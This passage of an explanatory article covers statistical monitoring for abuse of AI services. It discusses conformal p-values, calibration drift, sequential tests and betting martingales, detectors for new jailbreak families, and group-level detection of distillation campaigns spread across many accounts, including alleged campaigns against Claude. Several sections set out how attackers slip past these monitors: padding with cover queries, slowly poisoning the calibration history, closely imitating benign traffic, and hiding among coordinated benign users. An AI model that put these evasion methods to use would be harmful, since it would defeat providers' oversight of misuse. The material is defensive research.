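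The size of the calibration set also affects what the procedure can detect. With 10,000 accounts, q = 10% and 4,999 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0002, which is within the limit kq/m only if k is at least 20. The detector could therefore never flag a lone attacker, though it could flag 50 accounts that all scored higher than every benign example.

All these p-values depend on the same calibration set, so they tend to be too small or too large together. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate, on average over calibration sets, but other standard methods fail. Fisher's combination test, for example, adds up the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outliers, so it adds up their shared error too. When both sets are large and there are three times as many test points as calibration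 points, a nominal 5% test raises false alarms 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%.

The proof that Benjamini–Hochberg controls false discoveries requires benign accounts to be independent, which they aren't if thirty of them belong to pupils with the same homework. An adversary may also interfere with the data, which disrupted this control in simulations in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (2025).

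### Drift

If a provider calibrates a detector in July and schools reopen in September, benign windows will contain more homework questions and rank higher among July's scores. The traffic is no longer exchangeable with the calibration data, so the false-alarm rate rises even though nobody is attacking. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *WATCH* that standard conformal monitoring can raise unnecessary alarms after a mild, harmless change, because it tests the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

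They propose weighted p-values, which give more weight to past observations that resemble current traffic. Suppose students produced 10% of windows during calibration and now produce 30%. The provider multiplies the weight of each student window by 3 and of every other window by 7/9. Nine of the 999 past windows, all from students, score at least as high as a new student window. Counting the new window itself, the ordinary p-value is 10/1,000 = 0.01. The weighted p-value is 10 × 3/1,000 = 0.03, so a detector with a 1% limit no longer flags the window.

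The provider has to know how the mix of traffic has changed and assume that students still behave as before. It also has to decide which changes to accept, because reweighting its history to match all incoming traffic would adjust for a distillation attack just as it does for the new school year.

Khilar, an independent researcher, used 24 weeks of real conversations from WildChat to measure how drift affects detectors, in an October 2026 preprint that appears not to have been peer-reviewed. One detector was an MMD window test modelled on the one by Liu and colleagues. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms on the eight preceding weeks, it flagged 11.6% of benign windows. Liu and colleagues had found a false alarm rate of 0.3%, but their tests did not include drift. If the 11.6% rate applied to the million windows discussed earlier, only about one alarm in 1,300 would be real.

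Khilar attributes the excess to drift and to weekly changes in the number of active accounts, but the small number of weeks may also be a cause. Khilar drew 40 windows from each of eight weeks, and the resulting 320 calibration scores would be enough for a 1% threshold if the windows were independent. However, windows from the same week share its trends. If all the windows in each week had nearly the same score, there would be only eight distinct values, and a new week's score would exceed all of them one time in nine, or 11%, even without drift.

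A score that compares how concentrated a group's queries are at two scales was affected less than others, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. Khilar's explanation is that the score is a ratio within one group of accounts, so changes that affect everybody largely cancel out.

### Why shuffling gives too low a threshold

A provider can't make up for having so few weeks by shuffling a year of queries and splitting them into as many artificial benign windows as it likes. Shuffling removes the variation between weeks that the threshold has to allow for.

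Suppose mathematics makes up 1% of queries in most weeks but 11% in one week out of ten, when there are exams. The yearly average is 2%. If the year's queries are shuffled, a window of 1,500 contains about 30 mathematics queries, and only about 1% of such windows contain more than 43. Without shuffling, a window from an ordinary week contains about 15 and one from an exam week about 165. A detector with a threshold of 43 would therefore raise a false alarm in every exam week, or 10% of the time instead of 1%.

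Drawing whole accounts at random fails for a similar reason. The thirty pupils with the same homework are all active in the same week, but a random draw from a year's accounts would rarely include many of them. A detector that looks for groups of similar accounts would then have a threshold based on data with almost no groups like school classes. Khilar warns that such a calibration "will look fine in a notebook and fire constantly in production".

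Calibrating on whole past weeks preserves the query patterns that exams and classes produce. The provider scores each past week exactly as it scores the current one, by comparing it with the few weeks before it. This moving comparison, which Khilar calls a lagged reference, adjusts for slow drift. In the example, the threshold rises to about 180 mathematics queries. An attacker could then add about 160 to an ordinary week's window without causing an alarm, so getting the false-alarm rate right makes attacks harder to detect.

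Khilar compared three methods of calibration on eight later weeks, using thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms:

| Calibration | False alarms, 100 accounts per window | False alarms, 500 accounts per window |
|---|---|---|
| Early weeks only | 18.8% | 56.2% |
| Recent whole weeks | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Recent whole weeks, lagged reference | 3.4% | 28.7% |

Setting the threshold from recent whole weeks of data controlled false alarms for small windows but not for large ones. This is presumably because chance variation shrinks as a window grows, while a change in what people ask about does not. Large windows therefore reveal harmless drift as well as diluted attacks, so a window size that looks best on shuffled data may be too large for a real service.

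### How much a quiet record proves

In one of Khilar's tests, a detector raised no false alarms in 960 benign windows. If the windows were independent and the true false-alarm rate were f, the chance of this result would be (1 − f)⁹⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.3%. Any higher rate would make the result even less likely, so about 0.3% would be an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence.

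But those windows came from only 24 weeks, and Khilar treats the week as the independent unit. The calculation becomes

(1 − f)²⁴ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 0.117

The data are therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 12%. Confirming a rate of 1% or less would take 299 weeks without an alarm, nearly six years, and by then the early weeks would be weak evidence about current traffic. A provider could test shorter periods, such as days, but adjacent days share many trends, so each would provide less evidence than an independent day.

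Khilar later fixed every setting and ran the three main detectors once on 17 new weeks of traffic. With thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate, the detectors raised alarms on 1.8% to 1.9% of benign windows using the first text encoder and on 0% to 1.3% using a second. Khilar advises providers to expect about twice the false alarm rate they set. This seems a reasonable but rough rule for similar traffic, because the false alarms with the first encoder came from only two or three of the 17 weeks.

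Small weekly false-alarm rates also add up. On the new weeks, about a quarter of simulated services with no attack had at least one alarm within 16 weeks, almost exactly what a weekly rate of 1.8% would produce (1 − 0.982¹⁶ ≈ 25%). Other methods, such as conformal test martingales, limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

### Attacks in the calibration history

Regular recalibration keeps up with drift, but it also lets undetected attacks into the score history. A threshold for 1% false alarms is roughly the tenth-highest score among 1,000 past windows. If ten or more of those windows contain attacks that score very high, they determine the threshold even if all the others are clean, and a new attack has to score higher still to cause an alarm.

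Attack traffic that grows slowly enough to become part of the history can exploit this. In Khilar's first set of weeks, such a change cut one detector's detection rate from 95% to 12%. In the 17 new weeks, the losses were worse for two of the three main detectors:

| Detector | Clean history | Contaminated history |
|---|---|---|
| Hollowed selection | 98% | 32% |
| Multi-outlier selection | 89% | 0% |
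| Two-scale test | 80% | 2% |

All three look for groups of accounts with unusual queries in common and differ mainly in how they select and score the groups.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that contamination usually makes conformal tests too conservative, so they miss outliers instead of raising extra false alarms. This is because extra high scores in the calibration data can only raise the threshold. Liu and colleagues got many false alarms from a contaminated reference set, but they contaminated the queries with which the detector compares each window, which raised the scores of clean windows. Their calibration scores stayed low because both batches in each comparison came from the same contaminated set.

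Deleting the highest-scoring windows from the history without checking them is unsafe, because the history may have been clean and the deleted windows benign. In that case, removing the top ten of 1,000 lowers the threshold to about the twentieth-highest original score and roughly doubles the false-alarm rate. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection* instead proposes labelling a small number of the observations that look most like outliers, for example 50. A reviewer may be able to label single images or jailbreaks, but a distiller's window can look just like one from a customer running a benchmark.

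Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of the reference set and calibration data alongside the regularly updated ones, and checking how the threshold moves over time. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest starting from a trusted reference set and controlling what enters it. The provider has reason to investigate if a window looks normal compared with last month's traffic but very unusual compared with a trusted copy from last year.

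In Khilar's first set of weeks, a frozen reference raised detection of the slow-growing attack from 12% to only 44%, with false alarms at 5.2%. Khilar also tried an automatic test for a growing gap between scores against the frozen and recent references, but it detected just 3% of these attacks. Benign traffic also drifts away from the frozen reference over time, so a gap may mean only that people have started asking about other things.

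## Gathering evidence over a stream of queries

A false-alarm rate of 1% applies to a single test. A provider that monitors an account tests it again after every query or every week, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Tests that reuse earlier queries are not independent, so the chance grows more slowly, but it keeps growing as long as the provider keeps testing.

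The Bonferroni correction would help only if the provider knew the number of tests in advance. Even then, the provider would judge each test separately, so ten mildly suspicious weeks in a row would never raise an alarm. Sequential tests avoid both problems by keeping a running total of the evidence.

### Wald's sequential test

The oldest of these methods is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. It adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratio Λ(x) = P_a(x)/P_b(x), starting from S₀ = 0:

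Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ + ln Λ(xₙ)

After each query, the test stops and reports an attack if Sₙ has reached an upper limit, stops and reports benign traffic if it has reached a lower limit, and otherwise waits for the next query. For a false-alarm rate of about α and a miss rate of about m, the upper limit is ln[(1 − m)/α] and the lower limit is ln[m/(1 − α)].

Suppose 2% of benign queries concern school mathematics, and the provider is looking for an attacker who mixes in other topics so that only 10% of the attacker's queries concern mathematics. A mathematics query then adds ln(10/2) = 1.61 to the total, and any other query adds ln(90/98) = −0.085. With α = 1% and m = 10%, the upper and lower limits are 4.50 and −2.29. Three mathematics queries among the first six bring the total to 4.57 and raise an alarm. An account whose first 27 queries are all on other topics passes as benign.

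If the queries are independent and the provider knows P_a, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer queries on average.

### When the attack starts later

An account may behave normally for months before someone uses it for an attack, and Wald's test would have declared it benign long before the attack. Removing the lower limit doesn't help much, because each benign query lowers the total by 0.051 on average. After 1,000 benign queries, the total is about −51. The attacker raises it by about 0.084 per query, so they can send about 600 queries before it returns to zero.

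CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + ln Λ(xₙ))

CUSUM raises an alarm when Cₙ reaches a threshold h. A long benign history no longer protects the attacker, but after each return to zero, random variation in benign queries can again push Cₙ up to h. False alarms are therefore inevitable eventually, and the provider can only control how often they occur. With independent benign queries, the average wait for a false alarm is at least eʰ queries. This lower bound is about 100 queries for h = 4.6 and 10,000 for h = 9.2, but doubling h also roughly doubles the time it takes to detect a real attack.

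The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is closely related to CUSUM and uses the update Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × Λ(xₙ). It adds up the evidence for every possible starting time of an attack, while CUSUM uses only the starting time that makes an attack look most likely.

### Betting against benign traffic

A test martingale limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the provider watches. It can be thought of as the wealth of a bettor who starts with 1 unit of money and bets, before each query, that the traffic is not benign. The bettor never bets more than they have. If the traffic is benign, the odds are fair, so the expected wealth after each bet equals the wealth before it. Large wealth is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

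Ville's inequality states how strong this evidence is:

Pr[wealth ever reaches 1/α] ≤ α

To see why, take α = 1% and suppose the bettor stops on reaching 100 units. Fair bets cannot raise the average final wealth above 1. If the bettor reached 100 units with probability above 1%, those cases alone would push the average above 1, so the probability is at most 1%.

The likelihood ratio is one such bet. In the mathematics example, it multiplies the bettor's wealth by 5 after a mathematics query and by 0.918 after any other. On benign traffic, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1, so the bet is fair.

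*Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the more general term e-value for a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The bettor's wealth at any fixed time is an e-value, and a provider can multiply e-values from independent data to combine their evidence.

### Betting on conformal p-values

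The likelihood ratio requires P_a, which the provider rarely knows. A conformal test martingale uses bets on conformal p-values instead. *An optimality property of the Bayes-Kelly algorithm* (2024) states that these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if the observations are independent draws from one distribution. The bettor wagers that the p-values will be smaller than uniform draws would be.

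A betting function f(p) gives the factor by which each p-value multiplies the bettor's wealth. The bet is fair if the average of f(p) between 0 and 1 is 1. One function that meets this condition is f(p) = 1/(2√p), which makes money when p is below 0.25 and loses it when p is above. Here are five p-values from successive windows:

| p-value | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
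| 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 0.64 | 0.625 | 7.8 |
| 0.0025 | 10 | 78.1 |

With α = 5%, the detector raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20, which happens at the fifth window. With α = 1%, the threshold is 100, so the detector continues testing. A sixth p-value of 0.15 or less, though unremarkable by itself, would be enough to raise the alarm.

Prinster and colleagues use a gentler function, 1 + ε(p − 0.5). With ε = −1, the same five p-values produce a wealth of only 3.5, but typical wealth on benign traffic shrinks by about 4% per window instead of 18%. Such losses matter if the attack starts late. After 24 benign windows, a bettor using 1/(2√p) typically has about 0.01 units left and must multiply them by 10,000 to trigger an alarm. Ding and colleagues address this by dividing the initial stake among bettors who start at different times.

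Whether the p-values are independent depends on how the provider computes them. To keep them independent, Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, ranks each new observation among all the earlier ones and itself, breaking ties at random. If the provider instead uses a single fixed calibration set, the p-values share that set's errors, so the bettor's capital can grow large even on benign traffic.

The history also needs to include other users' benign queries. If a detector ranks an account's queries only against that account's earlier ones, it tests whether the account's behavior has changed, so it would never flag an attacker who sends the same mix of queries from the first day.

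### How long detection takes

Suppose the bettor knows P_a and bets with the likelihood ratio. During an attack, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth rises by ln Λ(x) with each query, and the average rise is

D = Σ P_a(x) ln[P_a(x)/P_b(x)]

where the sum covers every kind of query. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the attack traffic from benign traffic. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. The logarithm has to climb from 0 to ln(1/α) at an average of D per query, so

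expected delay ≈ ln(1/α)/D

For α = 1%, ln(1/α) is 4.61. A divergence of 0.5 then gives a delay of about 9 queries, and a divergence of 0.05 gives about 92. The formula leaves out how far the last query overshoots the threshold, so it is least accurate for short delays.

An attacker who imitates benign traffic imperfectly reduces D but doesn't bring it to zero. Khilar concludes that such an attacker gains time rather than invisibility. The table applies the formula to the mathematics example:

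| Attacker's share of mathematics | D per query | Queries before alarm | Mathematics queries among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.63 | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.084 | 55 | 5 |
| 4% | 0.0079 | 580 | 23 |
| 3% | 0.0022 | 2,080 | 62 |

An attacker who imitates benign traffic more closely can therefore collect more mathematics answers before the alarm, but must send many more queries. At a mathematics share of 3%, the attacker sends 62 mathematics queries, while benign traffic of the same volume would contain about 42.

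These delays assume that the provider bets on the right attack. If it bets on a 10% share of mathematics, it loses money on average whenever the true share is below about 5%, so it would probably never catch the attacker at 4%, however long the attack lasted. The provider can instead split its initial stake across several possible shares. With ten equal stakes, the one on the right share has to grow from 0.1 units to 100, a factor of 1,000, which adds about 27 queries to the delay of 55.

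A conformal martingale has the same difficulty, because choosing its betting function requires guessing how small an attack's p-values will be. It also can't use any information about the attack that the anomaly score leaves out. For the martingale, D measures how far the p-values are from a uniform distribution, rather than how far the queries are from benign ones.

If benign traffic drifts from the calibration data by a divergence of D = 0.05 per observation, a well-chosen bet will cause an alarm after about 92 observations, just as it would for an attack with the same divergence.

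### Faster alarms or a lasting guarantee

Khilar compared a weekly test with a conformal martingale on simulated extraction campaigns of about 1,640 queries a week. Both used the two-scale test, the ratio score described in the previous section. Against a campaign that did not disguise its mathematics questions, the weekly test typically raised its first alarm in week 1 and the martingale in week 3.

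The martingale was slower because one week can supply only limited evidence. With 320 calibration windows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/321, and Khilar's betting function converts this to a multiplier of about 9.4. Two weeks of the most extreme scores therefore give a wealth of about 88, just short of the 100 needed at α = 1%. With the betting function 1/(2√p), an alarm in the first week would require about 40,000 calibration windows.

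Khilar estimates that a small model trained on the answers collected before the alarm gained 8.8 percentage points on school mathematics if the alarm came in week 1, and 12.7 if it was delayed until week 3. But the martingale has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm if its assumptions hold, whereas the weekly test's false alarms add up over time.

When ordinary prompts made up half of the campaign, the first alarm moved to week 3 for the weekly test and week 15 for the martingale. On the 17 later weeks of traffic, neither the weekly test nor the martingale raised an alarm within 16 weeks. The score caused this failure, since no method of combining evidence can compensate for p-values that look benign. Hollowed selection, another of Khilar's detectors, still caught such campaigns in week 1, but Khilar did not run the martingale on it and calls the delay it would have shown the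 most important number missing from the study.

Some providers may not need a guarantee that lasts for ever. Vovk notes that many people consider such a guarantee too strict, and develops conformal versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts that instead limit how often false alarms occur. These suit a service that can tolerate one wasted investigation a year.

The threshold 1/α has to work for every fair betting strategy, so it is often higher than a particular strategy needs. Ding and colleagues set a lower threshold by running the strategy on separate benign streams of a fixed length, recording the highest wealth in each, and ranking these maxima. With 99 streams and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-smallest maximum. If that were 12 instead of the usual 20, the expected delay at D = 0.05 would fall from about 60 observations to 50. However, the guarantee then covers only a stream of the same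 length as the benign ones.

A provider that monitors individual accounts has thousands of benign streams to use for this, but one that monitors its whole service has only one. At α = 5% the method needs at least 19 benign runs, so a provider with a single stream would need nearly six years to collect enough separate 16-week runs.

### When one query leads to the next

All these methods treat the observations as independent or at least exchangeable, and an individual user's queries are neither. A pupil doing homework may well ask three mathematics questions in a row, which would trigger Wald's test in the earlier example. Similarly, if a user asks one odd question with a p-value of 0.04, rewords it four times, and all five versions get the same p-value, the bettor's wealth grows to 2.5⁵, or about 98, even though the five queries amount to only one piece of unusual evidence.

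Overlapping windows have the same effect. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured it in software that monitors forecasting models, not user queries. They ran a conformal martingale 60 times on simulated data in which nothing went wrong, with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%. With fresh data for each observation, two or three runs raised an alarm, as expected. When consecutive observations shared 95 of their 96 values, 58 or 59 runs did. Using only every 96th observation, so that none overlapped, restored the 5% guarantee.

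A detector that scores the latest 1,500 queries after every new one has an extreme form of this problem, because consecutive windows share 1,499 queries. The provider can instead use non-overlapping windows or treat a whole conversation as one observation. Both options slow detection and only partly solve the problem, because conversations with the same person still resemble each other. Treating each account or week as a single observation is safer but even slower.

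### Jailbreaks that change over time

So far we have assumed that P_a stays the same throughout an attack, but the jailbreaks people use change from month to month. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated between February and December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The weekly retraining described earlier prevented this decline without new human labels. Each week the classifier labelled the new prompts, and Piet and colleagues retrained it on those labels. This worked as well as retraining on human labels because new jailbreaks resembled older ones closely enough for the classifier to recognise most of them. The researchers expect this method to fail if an entirely new technique appears suddenly.

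For that case, they built a second detector that tests what a suspicious prompt does:

1. If the model's answer to a prompt is harmful, another model separates the exploit from the forbidden request.
2. The detector combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends them to a small language model.
3. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, it flags the exploit as a reusable jailbreak.

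This detector missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It was less accurate overall than the retrained classifier, but it caught some machine-generated jailbreaks that the classifier missed. It may miss an exploit's first use if the answer happens to be harmless, but people will reuse a popular exploit, which gives the detector more chances to catch it.

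The changes would probably be less smooth in practice than they are in the data. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from a simulation that used users' votes to draw ten a day from JailbreakChat. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not try to avoid the detectors.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, use a sequential test to notice when a new technique appears. Their null hypothesis is that a stream of attack prompts comes from one of several known attack methods, so a switch from one known method to another should not cause an alarm. For each prompt, the detector computes a conformal p-value against every known method, using the Mahalanobis distance between the language model's internal activations. It then applies this rule:

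1. For each known method, average −ln p over the last ten prompts. The average is about 1 if the prompts come from that method, and higher if they don't.
2. Take the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the best-fitting known method.
3. Raise an alarm if this number stays above a threshold for three consecutive prompts.

In one set of tests the threshold was about 2.4, which corresponds to a typical p-value of 0.09 for even the best-fitting method. Three consecutive windows of ten prompts cover 12 prompts in total, so after a switch between known methods, the old method stops affecting the decision once 12 new prompts have arrived, which Qian and colleagues call finite forgetting. Until then, a window that mixes the two methods may fit neither and cause a false alarm.

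Qian and colleagues compared this rule with a Shiryaev–Roberts procedure that accumulates evidence over the whole stream. The test streams contained 1,000 prompts and switched to an unseen method halfway through. The windowed rule detected 45.8% of the switches and the cumulative procedure 64.8%. Limiting the cumulative procedure to the last ten prompts cut its detection rate to 37.7%, so the longer memory explains its advantage. The full cumulative procedure also raised fewer false alarms on switches between known methods (0.3% against 0.6%).

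Neither detector has a guarantee over all time, partly because every p-value depends on the same calibration data. The streams also contained only attack prompts. Ordinary queries, such as a request for a recipe, presumably also fit none of the known attack methods, so a provider would have to filter out benign traffic first.

Qian and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks to measure how much the alarms would add to MTK, the jailbreak detector discussed earlier. MTK alone intercepted 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Sending every prompt after an alarm to stricter review raised this to 47.1% with the windowed rule and 49.7% with the cumulative one, assuming that the review always stops the harmful answer.

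Across the eleven attack methods in the study, the windowed rule's detection rate rose with the gap between the new method and the most similar known one (a correlation of 0.98). A jailbreak that closely resembles even one known method is therefore hard to recognise as new, although a classifier trained on the known method has a better chance of catching it.

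## Attacks spread over many accounts and attacks that imitate ordinary use

In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had tried to copy its Claude models through 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with unrelated requests from other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

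These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors. If they are right, a detector that judges one account at a time isn't enough.

### Templates and relays

The campaigns described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) should differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. The largest, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million queries a day, or about 860 each, and every request contained the same instruction. A provider could find such accounts by their volume or by the repeated text.

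According to the same report, Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model. Their requests are adversarial queries because Moonshot sent them as part of an attack, but the customers wrote them for ordinary reasons.

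### What Anthropic says it has done

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new measures have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* specifies that this data is Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers. It also gives a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* attributes to a two-stage classifier.

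Most of the measures in these accounts are not anomaly tests:

| Measure | Kind of defence |
|---|---|
| Classifiers that recognise attempts to extract reasoning | Trained classifier |
| Matching accounts by network data, payments, timing or wording | Account linking |
| Identity checks on suspicious accounts | Access control |
| Summarised reasoning, and limits on moving it between accounts | Change to the product |
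| Bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries | Enforcement |
| "Behavioral fingerprinting" | Unexplained, so it may include anomaly tests |

The 90–99% figure is weak evidence about anomaly detection because the changes to the product would reduce extraction even if Anthropic detected nobody. The figure also covers only the extraction Anthropic recognises, and a distiller who trains on Claude's final answers may not need the reasoning. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that the results come from the company's own measurements, not an independent audit.

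### Finding accounts that depart from normal together

Account linking fails if the attacker hides the network, payment and device data that connect the accounts. Khilar studied what a provider can still learn from the queries alone. Each week, Khilar's detector takes five steps:

1. It gives every account a fingerprint, a list of numbers that summarises what its queries are about.
2. It measures how each fingerprint differs from the benign traffic of the preceding four weeks. This step is called whitening.
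3. It calculates how similar these differences are for every pair of accounts and puts the results in a matrix.
4. It uses the matrix's leading eigenvector to pick out a suspect group.
5. It scores the group and raises an alarm if the score is higher than nearly all those from past weeks.

The fingerprint comes from 300 random probes. Each probe turns every query into an arrow of length 1, whose angle depends on the query's embedding, and adds up the account's arrows. For a probe ω and embeddings x₁ to xₙ, the sum is

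ρ(ω) = e^(−iω·x₁) + … + e^(−iω·xₙ)

where each term is one arrow, written as a complex number. Four arrows at 10°, 15°, 20° and 25° add up to a length of 3.98, while four at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° cancel out. An account that keeps returning to one topic therefore gets longer sums than one with varied interests.

Some topics are popular with everyone, so the detector subtracts what n ordinary queries would produce:

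y = V^(−1/2) (ρ − nμ) / √n

Here μ and V are the mean and covariance matrix of a single benign query's arrows. The squared length of y is the account's squared Mahalanobis distance, so a longer y means a more unusual account. The direction of y reflects how the account is unusual, for example in asking about mathematics rather than chemistry.

For two accounts a and b, the entry in the matrix is

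C(a, b) = (yₐ · y_b) / r

where r is the number of components in y. The entry is large when both accounts depart strongly from ordinary traffic in the same direction. The leading eigenvector assigns a weight to each account. It maximises the sum of C(a, b) times the two accounts' weights, over all pairs and including each account paired with itself, while the squared weights add up to 1. The suspect group is the smallest set of accounts that carries half of the total weight.

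Suppose y has only two components. An attacker asks about mathematics from three accounts, each with y = (4, 0), while a benign chemistry student has y = (0, 5). The matrix entries are 16/2 = 8 for every pair of the attacker's accounts, including each account paired with itself, 25/2 = 12.5 for the student paired with herself, and 0 for the student paired with any of the attacker's accounts. Putting all the weight on the student gives a sum of 12.5. Spreading it equally over the attacker's accounts gives nine entries of 8, each multiplied by 1/3, for a total of 24. The leading eigenvector therefore has its weight on the attacker's accounts.

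### Removing the effect of cover queries

The attacker can replace half of each account's queries with ordinary ones. This halves y to (2, 0), so the entries between the attacker's accounts fall from 8 to 2 and their total falls from 24 to 6. The student's 12.5 is now the largest, so the detector picks the wrong account.

Padding made y shorter but did not change its direction. Khilar's best detector, hollowed selection, makes use of this. It rescales every y to length 1 and deletes each account's comparison with itself. The three attacker accounts now have entries of 1 with one another and a total of 2, padded or not, while the student resembles nobody and has a total of 0. (The full method also subtracts the week's average y, to remove changes that affect everybody.)

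Hollowed selection and the original two-scale test use the same score. They measure how concentrated the group's queries are at a coarse scale, which reflects broad topics, and at a fine one, which reflects near-duplicates. With S = 1 for independent ordinary queries, the score is

T = ln S(coarse) − ln S(fine)

A group that asks many different questions about one topic might have S = 40 at the coarse scale and 2 at the fine scale, for a score of 3.0. A company whose accounts all paste nearly the same text might have S = 40 at the coarse scale and 25 at the fine scale, for a score of 0.5.

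Khilar designed the score on the theory that distillers remove duplicates from their questions, while benign groups repeat themselves. The experiments didn't support this theory. Repeating questions exactly lowered detection only from 79% to 73%, and the detector still caught 94% of campaigns that put a fixed template around every question. It also caught campaigns of human-written mathematics questions more often than machine-generated ones. It seems to detect any group of accounts that concentrates on a topic rare in ordinary traffic.

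### One test on 17 unseen weeks

In the simulated campaigns, 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, and no account sent more than a typical user. The benign accounts were IP addresses in WildChat. Khilar counted a campaign as caught only if the detector raised an alarm when the window included the campaign and no alarm when it didn't.

The table gives the share caught in the earlier run on 17 new weeks, where false alarms were just under 2%. Multi-outlier selection works like hollowed selection but considers groups from up to 20 eigenvectors and keeps the highest score.

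| Traffic added to the window | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions, undisguised | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Same, half padding | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Random real prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Benign benchmark run, 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Benign benchmark run, 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

In these tests, and in others with a second encoder or larger windows, the three detectors caught 86% to 100% of undisguised campaigns by comparing accounts. Detectors that judged accounts one at a time had caught at most 1% of such campaigns in the weeks used for development. Only hollowed selection caught padded campaigns. It caught 50% to 57% of them in repeated runs with the first encoder, 89% with the second, and 96% in the larger windows.

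An alarm identifies only some of the attacker's accounts, which is enough to start an investigation but not to stop the campaign. In the development weeks, at least 94% of the accounts in groups that the two-scale test flagged belonged to the attacker, but those groups contained only 12% to 31% of the attacker's accounts.

Attackers can also influence which accounts the detector flags. When five of the 50 accounts sent the most distinctive queries, the two-scale test flagged those five and none of the other 45. Hollowed selection still flagged about half of the other 45, because it does not account for how strongly an account departs from ordinary traffic.

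### Benign coordination

Flags on the benchmark runs in the table are false alarms. The runs simulate a customer who sends GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, to a model from several accounts. Hollowed selection flagged every ten-account run, just as it flagged every undisguised campaign. A benchmark with a broad mix of subjects set off the two-scale test in only 2% to 7% of the development weeks.

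Khilar calls it benign coordination when ordinary users ask similar things in the same week. Pupils share homework, companies run the same script from many accounts, and people follow the news. The release of a new model can also change many users' behaviour at once. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, but many honest customers presumably switched quickly too.

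A detector that flags unusual groups of accounts must not flag the most unusual benign group in a normal week, so it can catch only attacks that stand out more than that group. In a simulation with image queries and 100 accounts, adding one tight benign cluster of ten accounts to each window cut detection from 100% to zero.

To measure benign coordination, Khilar compared the hollowed matrix's largest eigenvalue for real weeks with its value after shuffling queries between accounts. A ratio of 1 would mean that the accounts were no more alike than expected by chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the 17 later weeks (3.06 with the second encoder). Attackers can therefore be much harder to find in the same public chatbot log a few months later. A provider with business customers who run scripts might have more benign coordination than either period, though nobody outside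 the company can check.

### When the attacker has a small share of the accounts

The attacker controlled roughly a tenth to a half of the accounts in the windows above. If 50 attacker accounts were hidden among 100,000, the share would be 0.05%.

Khilar tested smaller shares by pooling real accounts from different weeks. The thresholds in this table came from the same benign windows as the test, which a provider could not arrange in practice, so the results are optimistic:

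| Accounts | Attacker's share | Two-scale | Hollowed | Multi-outlier | Multi-outlier, half padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 0% | 100% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 3% | 100% | 17% |

Hollowed selection, the best detector in small populations, fails abruptly between 1,000 and 2,500 accounts. The attacker's accounts still resemble one another, but in the larger population a benign group has a larger total. In the earlier example, five pupils with the same homework would each have entries of 1 with the other four, for a total of 4, compared with the attacker's 2. The leading eigenvector would then pick out the pupils. When Khilar gave the two-scale score the attacker's true list of accounts, the score exceeded the threshold at every population size,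 so the difficulty was in choosing the right group to score.

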